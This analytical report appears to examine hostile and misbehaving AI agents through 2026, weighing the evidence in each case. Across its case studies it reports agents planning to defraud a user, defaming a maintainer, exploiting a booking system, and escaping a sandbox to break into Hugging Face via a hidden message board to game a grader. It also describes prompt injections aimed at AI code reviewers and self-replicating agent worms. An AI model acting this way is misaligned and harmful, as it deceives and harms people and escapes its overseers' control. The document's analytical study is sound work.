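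Green attributes the scam to a system that would use any means to complete its task, which he gives as "get the phone". But Knight had asked for a cheaper phone contract, and taking his phone would not have lowered his bill. The agent seems to have lost track of what it was meant to get and from whom. Confusion explains the scam at least as well as ruthlessness does, although a well-behaved model that had misunderstood the task would presumably not have attempted fraud.

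The missing safety training is the most obvious explanation, but Knight also replaced one company's model with another's, and the two may differ in how well they follow a long task. The agent's personality file probably still included the instruction to be a chaos gremlin. Claude had not proposed fraud in that role, but a model without safety training may take a mischievous character further. Running the unmodified gpt-oss 120b in the same set-up would have helped to separate these causes, but Green mentions no such run.

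Knight, who was reviewing OpenClaw as a product, concluded that he would not recommend it to most people, and that if the second Molty were his real assistant he would have to fire it or "perhaps enter witness protection". Because he never asked for anything destructive, his test provides little evidence about malicious operators and more about what might happen when a careless one uses an altered model to run an agent with access to their email.

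### Reruns of ChaosGPT

Nobody appears to have published a well-documented rerun of ChaosGPT on a newer model. Apart from the hostile OpenClaw agents that appeared on public platforms in 2026, there seems to be no reliable account of anyone else publicly giving an agent with working tools the goal of killing or subjugating people in general.

Others may still have tried. Typing five goals into a free program takes a few minutes, and a failed run makes a dull video. ChaosGPT also owed much of its audience to being first. A hobbyist who repeated it a year later might have drawn a few hundred viewers and no reporters, or kept the result private. More capable models may also have refused the role, leaving little to show.

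No one has published a rerun of ChaosGPT. Running its five goals on a 2023 model and a 2026 model in a closed environment would show how much of its failure came from the model and how much from goals that no agent could act on. The published tests changed the goal, the tools and the model all at once, so they can't separate these two causes.

### What a tester's own account can establish

If Knight's account is honest, an agent running in ordinary assistant software planned to defraud its own user. This one case can't show how often agents do this, because testers choose which runs to publish, as ChaosGPT's operator did. Nakajima, for example, might not have mentioned the BabyAGI run if it had begun with a list of wire suppliers.

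A tester's explanation of their own motive needs more caution than their description of events. Nakajima and Knight gave their accounts under their own names and had little to gain from misstating their motives. The Amazon hacker was anonymous, had committed a break-in and gave the benign explanation after the wiper had failed. That explanation would be far stronger if the hacker had told a third party beforehand that the code contained a deliberate error.

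Testers also cannot reliably report effects they do not observe. The hacker could not see what version 1.84.0 did on other people's computers, and Amazon could see little of it.

The Amazon Q episode is nevertheless the best documented of the three, because some of the evidence was outside both the hacker's and Amazon's control. Public logs show when each change to the code was made, how long Amazon stayed silent, and the gap in the hacker's story about June. Somebody had deleted the account's abusive complaint from GitHub by the time Bargury looked for it, but he found a copy in an independent archive of the site's activity.

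## What platform records show about hostile OpenClaw agents in 2026

Like the Amazon Q break-in, three episodes from early 2026 left public records that outsiders could examine. All three seem to have involved OpenClaw. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, an account named Evil called for human extinction. On GitHub, an account named hackerbot-claw broke into the build systems of well-known software projects. An agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code on GitHub.

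As with ChaosGPT's tweets, it is much easier to tell what each account did than whether a person was behind a particular step.

### The "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, with posts, comments, upvotes and topic-based communities, but only AI agents are supposed to write there. Fortune (2026) reports that people created many of the agents with OpenClaw.

Within days of the site's opening in late January, one of its most popular posts was "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", by an account named Evil. The manifesto had four articles, titled The Human Plague, Shatter The Cage, The Final Deletion and The World of Steel. According to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*, Evil called humans a failure "made of rot and greed" and promised to end their age. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that took the story from the British tabloid The Sun, quotes the manifesto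 as calling humanity a "biological error that must be corrected by fire".

Reported upvote counts for the manifesto vary widely. A comment under *36 000 ai agents are now speedrunning civilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 44,000 and ranks the manifesto third on the site where it was posted. The Express Tribune says tens of thousands, and We Got This Covered says more than 111,380. The lower figures may be earlier counts.

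None of these figures is good evidence that agents agreed with the manifesto. Ning Li of Tsinghua University counted 55,932 agents that had posted or commented on Moltbook by 10 February, and the highest upvote figure is about twice that. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, so silent accounts could have cast the remaining votes, but an account that votes and never writes may be just a script. One agent record that the security firm Wiz published had a score of 502,223 and 18 followers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, one prominent agent was campaigning against agents that upvoted automatically, but the blogger saw only one or two votes on most posts and wondered whether the agent had imagined the problem.

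The Express Tribune found little discussion under the post despite all the votes, and one of the agents that did reply mocked the manifesto as edgy. There is no report of an agent trying to carry out any of the four articles or proposing a first step. Nothing on the website could have helped Evil do more than publish text.

The manifesto is as ordinary for a language model as ChaosGPT's threats were, and Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably have produced one like it. Nobody knows what Evil's operator asked for, but the agent's name suggests that it, like ChaosGPT, was told to play a villain.

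### Anyone could post as any agent

It is not certain that an agent wrote the manifesto. Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database, which held a key for every registered agent, open to the internet. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Visitors could also write to the site's core systems without logging in.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded, in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quotes, that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

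Wiz showed that impersonation was possible, but not that anyone had impersonated Evil. There was little reason to do so, since a person who wanted to publish a manifesto could register an account and type one. The account name on a post from Moltbook's first days therefore does not establish that a particular agent, or any agent, wrote it.

### Li's test for human prompting

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to get round this problem by looking at when accounts posted instead of what they wrote. The first version of the study appeared on 7 February and covered 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments. A second version five days later covered 226,938 posts.

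The method depends on the heartbeat, the OpenClaw feature that wakes an agent on a schedule. Moltbook instructed agents to visit at most once every four hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, and people sleep, go to work and get excited, so their interventions should make the intervals uneven.

Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.18. Another account leaves gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 18 minutes and 11.5 hours. The average is 3 hours and the standard deviation is about 4.9 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.6. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as running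 alone and accounts above 1.0 as prompted by people, and left those in between unclassified.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Apparently running alone | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Apparently prompted by people | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The results changed a lot in five days, partly because accounts that had looked regular over a short period looked irregular over a longer one. The second version also excluded the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times.

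Li then looked for the first post in each of six stories that had made Moltbook famous: claims of consciousness, a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages, and agents writing about "my human". None began with an account that clearly acted on its own. The posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts, and "my human" came from Moltbook's own suggestions to agents. Li concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories, including the hostile ones.

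### How strong the evidence is for the hostile posts

The evidence on the hostile posts is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The first anti-human post that Li found dates from 01:01 UTC on 30 January, and its author's coefficient was 0.881, in the unclear range. This author may not have been Evil, since Li searched by keyword for hostile posts in general. So the timing test, the study's main idea, did not settle the case that had frightened people most.

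Moltbook went offline after the breach. When it came back, it had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, a 7.22-fold drop and the largest among the six stories. Li took this to mean that hostile posts needed people to keep producing them.

They may have, but other explanations fit the same drop. The manifesto had been news for a few days, and people may have tired of the joke. All six topics declined, including the one Li attributes to the platform's own suggestions. More than 37,000 new agents also arrived after the period the first version covered, which would dilute any early craze. And since every agent had lost its login, a fall in posts about a topic doesn't show whether people had been prompting the agents or had set them up once and never reconnected them.

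Li's study contradicts itself about which agents came back first after the shutdown. Li reports that agents prompted by people did, since 87.7% of accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. Elsewhere, the second version explains a high share of regular accounts in the first three days by saying that self-running agents resumed before people did because they needed no reconfiguring. The dates are also inconsistent. Li gives the shutdown as 44 hours, from 31 January to 3 February, but the exact times in the study are almost 68 hours apart. Starting the shutdown on 1 February, as the introduction does, would fix the arithmetic.

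In the first version, irregular accounts also had more promotional content and more throwaway owners, which supported the idea that people were behind them. Neither link held up in the second version. Li acknowledges this, and also that there is no set of posts of known origin that could be used to check how often the method is wrong.

A more basic problem is that the timing of a post is evidence of who triggered it but reveals little about where its content came from. An operator can write "you are evil and despise humans" in an agent's personality file and leave it running. Its posts would then come at regular intervals, and Li's method would count them as autonomous, although a person had ordered the hostility. The method could also make the opposite mistake if a laptop kept losing its connection, because an unattended agent's posts would then be irregular, as if a person were prompting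 them.

Other evidence in the study supports Li's general picture better than the drop does. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first version's data, nearly all on one day, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li also found 118 identical posts that used the slogan "No more humans" to advertise upvote trading, all from accounts with very irregular timing. Anti-human posts were rare throughout, making up fewer than one in 200 posts even before the shutdown.

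It is therefore reasonable to think people produced much of Moltbook's hostility by prompting agents, giving them hostile roles or running scripts. Li's study does not show who wrote "TOTAL PURGE".

### How hackerbot-claw got in

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw drew less attention than Moltbook but was set up to do real damage. Someone created it on 20 February 2026. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. BoostSecurity, a company that makes security tools for software projects, identifies the agent's scaffold as OpenClaw.

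The account targeted the automatic checks that open-source projects run on proposed changes. On GitHub, a stranger who wants to change a project's code sends a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Many projects first test the proposed code on a temporary computer, which normally has few privileges. Some projects had set up their checks so that the stranger's code, or text the stranger controlled, such as a file name, ran with the project's own credentials. An attacker could then run commands with those credentials by sending a pull request, before anybody had read it.

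Security people had known about this weakness for years, and free tools can find it. BoostSecurity's scanner had flagged it in Trivy in November 2025, three months before the attack. Hackerbot-claw added speed and variety. According to Varun Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, it adapted its approach to each project's mistake, though every attempt was meant to download and run the same program. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against such attacks.

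### How many projects it broke into

Reports of the campaign give different totals, and Sharma's article alone gives three: at least four successes out of seven targets, at least six, and five out of seven. The reports mostly agree when each target is considered separately.

| Target | What happened | Did the attacker's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, a security scanner | Somebody took over the whole project | Yes |
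| awesome-go, a popular list of software | The account stole a temporary access token | Yes |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | The project's machine ran an altered script | Yes |
| A scanner made by Datadog | The account added a harmless change on a side branch | Yes |
| A Microsoft project | A step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes | Probably |
| RustPython, a programming tool | The machine began to process the hidden instruction, which then failed | Only a fragment |
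| Ambient Code's platform | An AI code reviewer spotted the attack and refused | No |

Sharma rates Datadog's case as likely, but Datadog has since confirmed it. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack from Datadog's side. The first attempt failed, and the second worked 18 minutes later. The intruder could then add a branch to the project, but Datadog's rules stopped it from changing the main code, and there were no important secrets to steal. The campaign therefore had four certain successes and one probable one out of seven. Counting six would include RustPython, where the attacker's main program never ran, and counting three would include only the cases Sharma treats as confirmed.

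The number of targets depends on the cut-off date and on what counts as a target. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), written for the AI security company Pillar Security, lists six because it leaves out RustPython, which the account attacked on 2 March. Datadog counts nine code repositories in six organisations. One was the repository for Datadog's main product, where the account filed two false bug reports with hidden instructions for the AI that sorts incoming reports. The AI declined to follow the instructions, which included writing a short fun story about hackerbot-claw.

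### What happened to Trivy

Trivy, a tool that thousands of organisations run automatically to check software for known security holes, suffered by far the worst damage. Somebody with a stolen token, a string that works like a password, deleted the project's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, 97 by Cohen's count. They then made the repository private under another name and put an empty one in its place. Stéphane Robert discovered this on 1 March when an ordinary installation failed on his home computer, as he describes in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*. Automated systems that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working at the same time.

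The attacker also published a tampered version of Trivy's extension for code editors. It quietly started any AI coding assistants installed on a programmer's computer, with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to collect passwords and keys and send them out. Nobody has published how many people installed it. One version was supposed to leave a visible trace on the victim's GitHub account, but researchers found none.

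Cohen puts all of this within 45 minutes on 28 February. The maintainers' own audit log, which Robert reproduces, gives a different order (times in UTC):

- 27 February, 00:18: a different account opens a pull request that triggers Trivy's vulnerable check.
- 27 February, 12:01: somebody starts using the stolen token.
- 28 February, 03:17: hackerbot-claw opens its own pull request.
- 1 March, 00:14: a script deletes the releases.
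- 1 March, 00:27: the repository disappears behind the empty one.

The log is the better source because Cohen was working from outside. It puts the deletions about 20 hours after hackerbot-claw's visit, and it means somebody probably had the token before hackerbot-claw arrived. The first bad version of the editor extension also came out on 27 February, the day before hackerbot-claw touched Trivy.

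The earlier account was called MegaGame10418. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* recovered the program it had used, an ordinary script, partly borrowed from a public tool, that copied secrets out of the machine's memory. The account had tried a similar trick on a practice repository a month before. A Trivy maintainer believes that MegaGame10418 and hackerbot-claw were the same attacker, based on the country code, the software used and the token. If so, as seems likely, a person or group was using at least two accounts, and only one of them claimed to be an AI.

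Hackerbot-claw left a message on Trivy's front page saying, in internet slang, that it had found and revoked an overpowered token and that the project was now safe. This was false, because someone used the compromised token to delete the project's releases the next day.

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials after the February attack but did not cancel the old ones all at once, according to Docker's *CVE 2026 33634*. On 19 March an attacker published a poisoned version of Trivy through several channels. In *20 Days Later* (2026), BoostSecurity considers it highly likely that this attacker used the token stolen in February. It is unknown whether the same person carried out both attacks, because tokens can be shared or sold. BoostSecurity describes no AI agent in the March attack, which was much more careful than February's.

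### Was hackerbot-claw autonomous?

Sharma describes the account as an autonomous bot, not a human attacker working weekends. Cohen's analysis is more careful, and it is the best available because it uses the account's public activity log.

Some of the timing is too fast for a person typing. The account once pushed its first change 11 seconds after copying a project, and it sent test proposals about a minute apart. On awesome-go, it took 11 minutes to go from confirming that its code had run to sending a version that stole the token. But an ordinary script can also act within 11 seconds if the change is prepared in advance, so speed shows automation but not necessarily an AI making decisions. The better evidence for a language model is that the account fitted its attacks to each project and reworded its instructions to Ambient Code's AI reviewer. The first set was openly manipulative, and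 12 minutes later the account tried again with text written to look like a routine policy.

Cohen also found signs that a person was involved. Somebody registered a related web address on 31 January, three weeks before the GitHub account existed. Ten of the 69 runs that updated the account's profile page were started by hand, in four sessions that fit the daytime and evenings of someone in the Americas, although Cohen has little confidence in the location. Half an hour after the Trivy break-in, somebody slowed those updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, which made the account less conspicuous. An agent could in principle have decided to do that, but it is the kind of thing a nervous person would do.

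Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and strategy and used a language model to carry them out, and that the "autonomous agent" label was partly a cover story. The audit log makes this more convincing, since the most damaging steps at Trivy happened before hackerbot-claw's visit or long after it. It is still unclear how much of the remaining work the model did. The claim about Claude Opus 4.5 comes only from the account's own profile, and none of the analysts had the prompts or the model's logs, which would resolve most of these questions.

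None of the known messages mention destroying humanity or harming anyone. The account presented itself as a helpful, slightly silly security researcher with a lobster emoji. The donation addresses it listed had received no money when Cohen checked them.

### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

On 10 February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, meant to speed up some of its code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project had reserved the task for people new to open source and wanted a human to take responsibility for any code written by an AI.

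The agent answered with a post on its own website, dated 11 February, that accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping. It had looked up his past contributions and argued that he was a hypocrite because he had made similar speed improvements himself. It also speculated that he felt threatened. It linked to the post from the Matplotlib discussion and later published an apology of sorts. Shambaugh described the incident on his blog on 12 February, and the operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. The dated pages make the order of events clear, but time zones and the date of Shambaugh's own post make it easy to date the attack a day early or late.

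According to the operator, the agent was a kind of social experiment. It ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts and was meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator said they sent it only short messages, did not tell it to attack Shambaugh and did not read the post before it went up. The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described it as a kind of god of scientific programming and told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it thought it was right. These instructions did not tell the agent to smear anyone, but a model playing that character could plausibly respond to a rejection with hostility.

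Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had written the attack unprompted, partly for a reason similar to Li's. The account was active day and night for about 59 hours, and the attack came about eight hours in. No single person works like that, so the agent was probably running unattended for most of that time. But the operator could have typed an angry suggestion in a minute, and the activity log would look much the same.

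The operator was also anonymous and had an obvious interest in denying that they had ordered a personal attack. They did not explain why they left the agent running for several days after it became notorious. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company would hold the full history of what the agent was told. Because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own personality file, the published version may not show which lines the operator wrote and which the agent wrote. Full message logs with timestamps would help a great deal in checking the operator's account.

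An agent does not need a combative personality to cause this kind of harm without being told to. Adamya Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a place*, describes an Australian who asked an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from the waiting list, which he had not asked for. His request was ordinary, as was the assignment given to Rathbun, if that agent's operator is telling the truth.

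### Threatening words as a warning sign

Of the three agents, Evil was the only one that threatened humanity, and it had the least effect. It needed access only to a website where almost anyone could post. Hackerbot-claw wrote jokes and reassurances while the person or people behind it were using a stolen token, and they damaged a project that thousands of organisations depended on. MJ Rathbun's attack harmed one man's reputation but did not get the agent's code accepted.

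Searching for hostile language to find dangerous agents would have turned up "TOTAL PURGE" at once, but it would have provided no useful information, and the search would probably have missed hackerbot-claw altogether. Datadog caught hackerbot-claw's first pull request within seconds, using an AI system that checks proposed code for signs of malice. In this case, the system found a command hidden in a file name.

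## Why the 2023 agents failed and what agents can do now

ChaosGPT managed only some web searches and a few tweets in 2023, while Hackerbot-claw stole a working access token from a real software project in 2026. Part of the difference came from their operators. Hackerbot-claw's operator picked targets that an agent could attack, while ChaosGPT's operator told it to destroy humanity. But the agents of 2023 also did badly when researchers tested them on ordinary jobs with sensible goals.

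No agent could have achieved ChaosGPT's goals, such as destroying humanity, so the more useful question is why it made so little progress towards them.

### Errors over many steps

An agent works in steps, and if each step independently succeeds with probability p, a job that needs n steps to go right succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish a 50-step job only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 95% of the time.

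| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | about 693 steps |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time can look impressive in a ten-step demonstration and be nearly useless on a fifty-step task. That probably explains some of the excitement about AutoGPT in April 2023, when most people saw it in short videos.

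The calculation is approximate because failures are not entirely independent and an agent can sometimes repair a failed step. Noticing and fixing four out of five mistakes can help as much as making one-fifth as many. It raises the effective success rate per step from 95% to 99%, and the chance of completing the 50-step job from 8% to 61%.

The assumption that steps fail independently is shakier. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, reports evidence against it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It ran an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk, tasks of similar length would nearly all have had mixed results.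 Instead, many tasks seem to contain one obstacle that the agent either can or can't get past. The arithmetic shows why long jobs are hard, but it doesn't predict scores well.

Accumulated errors also explain little of what ChaosGPT's operator published. Searching for bombs, saving notes and posting tweets took only a handful of steps, and most of them worked. Such errors would have stopped a ChaosGPT with a better plan, but the one in the videos ran into other limits first.

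### Other things that held ChaosGPT back

Planning was the most visible of these limits. The model could list next steps for any goal, but the steps didn't bring it closer to success, partly because its goals included no way to measure progress.

Its short-term memory was also small. An agent that loses the record of a failed attempt is likely to try the same thing again, so AutoGPT users could end up paying for a program stuck in a loop.

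Even with better reasoning, ChaosGPT would have lacked the means to carry out its destructive goals. It had no money beyond its operator's OpenAI account, no credentials except those the operator supplied, and no way to handle physical objects. Nuclear weapons are guarded, and it could not have obtained one by searching the web.

The agent also depended on OpenAI's model service, but there is no sign that OpenAI cut it off. The most likely immediate cause of its end is that the operator stopped running it, since there was less reason to continue after Twitter suspended the account.

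These explanations are partly guesswork, because only the operator saw the full runs. Two sets of tests from late 2023 help because they gave similar software clear goals and recorded where it went wrong.

### AutoGPT on the GAIA questions

GAIA is a set of 466 questions that are easy for people but tedious to answer. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, published it in November 2023. One of the easier questions is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to a US government website. A harder one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts and requires finding how many minutes a third astronaut spent in space. Every question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the responses.

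Level 1 questions need at most about five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

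AutoGPT's 0.4% on Level 2 amounts to one correct answer out of 245 questions. GPT-4 did better without any tools, by recalling facts from its training, so the scaffold made the model worse at these longer questions. AutoGPT was also slow, averaging 11.7 minutes on a Level 2 question, compared with 10.5 for people. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and settings partly caused the poor results. The best results came when a person picked the tools for each question, which suggests that choosing the next step was a particular weakness.

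These scores also imply that 95% per step is generous for AutoGPT. Even if every Level 2 question took ten steps, a 0.4% success rate would correspond to about 58% per step. This estimate is rough because the step counts come from human solutions and the calculation again assumes independent steps.

GAIA tests only how well an agent finds information and reasons about it. None of its tasks require opening an account, posting anything or persuading anybody, so its results don't show whether ChaosGPT could have manipulated people.

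AutoGPT's overall score on GAIA in 2023 works out to about 5%. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4, answered 64.8% of the benchmark's 165 public questions. The comparison somewhat favors the newer agent, because the answers to those questions had been online for two years and may have been in its training data.

### The ARC Evals tests

ARC Evals, which later renamed itself METR, ran a test closer to ChaosGPT's situation. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install themselves on new machines and change their approach when a strategy failed.

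The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system. Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server and stealing a student's university login with a fake email. The student had agreed to this, and the researchers intercepted the agents' emails. They also overrode refusals, because they were testing the agents' ability rather than their willingness.

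The agents completed 9 of the 48 attempts and partly completed 3 more. All four agents found the password. The best agent finished four tasks, and no agent finished any of the eight hardest.

In the phishing task, the best agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as its target, then wrote an email personalised for that person. Its copy of the university's login page was unconvincing. It tried to sign up with two web hosting companies, but a security check stopped it at the first, and it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page at the second.

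Other failures match the weaknesses described above:

- More than half of one agent's unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop.
- Agents that handed work to sub-agents often left out the account credentials the sub-agents needed.
- One agent, asked to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model and made up the data for it.
- Another, asked to make sure that its own program restarted after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the program down if it had been running on that machine.

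Depending on the task, the researchers gave these agents an email account, a debit card or an account for renting servers, all of which ChaosGPT lacked. The agents still failed, so more money and credentials probably would not have got ChaosGPT much further in 2023. A power-seeking goal made little difference either. The standard prompt for the simplest agent said that its ultimate goal was "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", but the agent struggled to look up a fact on Wikipedia.

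Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to survive and spread on their own. They also warned that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models, which might have better scaffolds and further training.

### How far time horizons have moved

METR now sums up progress in one number, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR:

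1. pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks, and takes an average of the successful times;
2. runs an agent on each task six times, and checks the successes for cheating;
3. fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t. The curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where k sets how steeply it falls;
4. reports h, the time at which the curve passes through 50%.

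Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

The best models of 2023 could do tasks that took people a few minutes, according to foxphilip in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. By March 2025, the best models could do tasks that took people about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had measured a doubling every seven months in the longer trend since 2019.

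| Model | Date of estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2023 | | a few minutes |
| Best model in March 2025 | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public model | November 2026 | 27 hours |

The later figures are much less precise than they look. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long people would need for some of them (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR warned on its page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the ones above it.

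The speed of improvement is much better established than the length of the time horizons. In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible error in the measured human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

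The same multiple of task length can also be a larger or smaller step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rise since 2023 was therefore easy to achieve, but most of the later rise was not.

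### Where the measure stops

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most work, they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons forecast from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six current models attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

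METR found the same weakness when it added open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some destructive tasks are much easier to check than others. An agent breaking into a computer can tell whether a password worked and keep trying until something does. Training a model by rewarding success, which has driven much of the progress in coding, suits this kind of task well. Feedback is much slower and less clear when an agent tries to turn a population against itself or plans anything that depends on how governments react. METR's curve is therefore a fairly good guide to how agents have improved at hacking, but a poor guide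 to how they would do at most of the goals on ChaosGPT's list.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing that model on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than it applies to public models.

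The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. During training in May, some had discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and found a way through it to the internet. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the notes, but agents set up a new message board by 8 July. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, checked that they worked and shared them with the others.

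Over the next few days the agents combined these credentials with previously unknown security flaws. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, nine days after the agents found the credentials and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

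The agents did all this to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. They looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Most agents already had the answer they needed but believed that the marking program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

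In the 2023 ARC Evals tests, agents failed to pass credentials to their own sub-agents. The 2026 agents shared stolen credentials and divided up the work, even though they were not supposed to be in contact. Their message board preserved information between runs, so one agent could pick up where another had stopped. When a command failed, they tried another way in, whereas a 2023 agent would repeat the same command.

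Their judgement was much less impressive. Some agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and stopped, and then another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI paid for the computing, and the agents that did most of the damage used an unusually large amount of it. An anonymous hobbyist with an API key could not have reproduced this in July 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) points out that such operations become easier when somebody removes a model's safeguards.

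### Can agents copy themselves?

ChaosGPT's fifth goal included replication, which it had no way to achieve. Its model ran on OpenAI's servers, and a copy of AutoGPT on another computer would only have called the same model with the same API key. Under the much stricter test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent replicates itself when it installs a complete working copy, including the model's parameters, on another machine without human supervision. The closest task in the 2023 tests was installing an open-weight model on a rented server, and the best attempt only started the server and downloaded some code.

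In tests, agents can now break into computers and copy themselves from one to the next. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports agents that did this along a chain of machines in different parts of the world. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an agent from one machine into an isolated virtual network of varied computers. It had to find a weakness in each target, gain administrator privileges and start an independent copy of itself there. It spread through the network using a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

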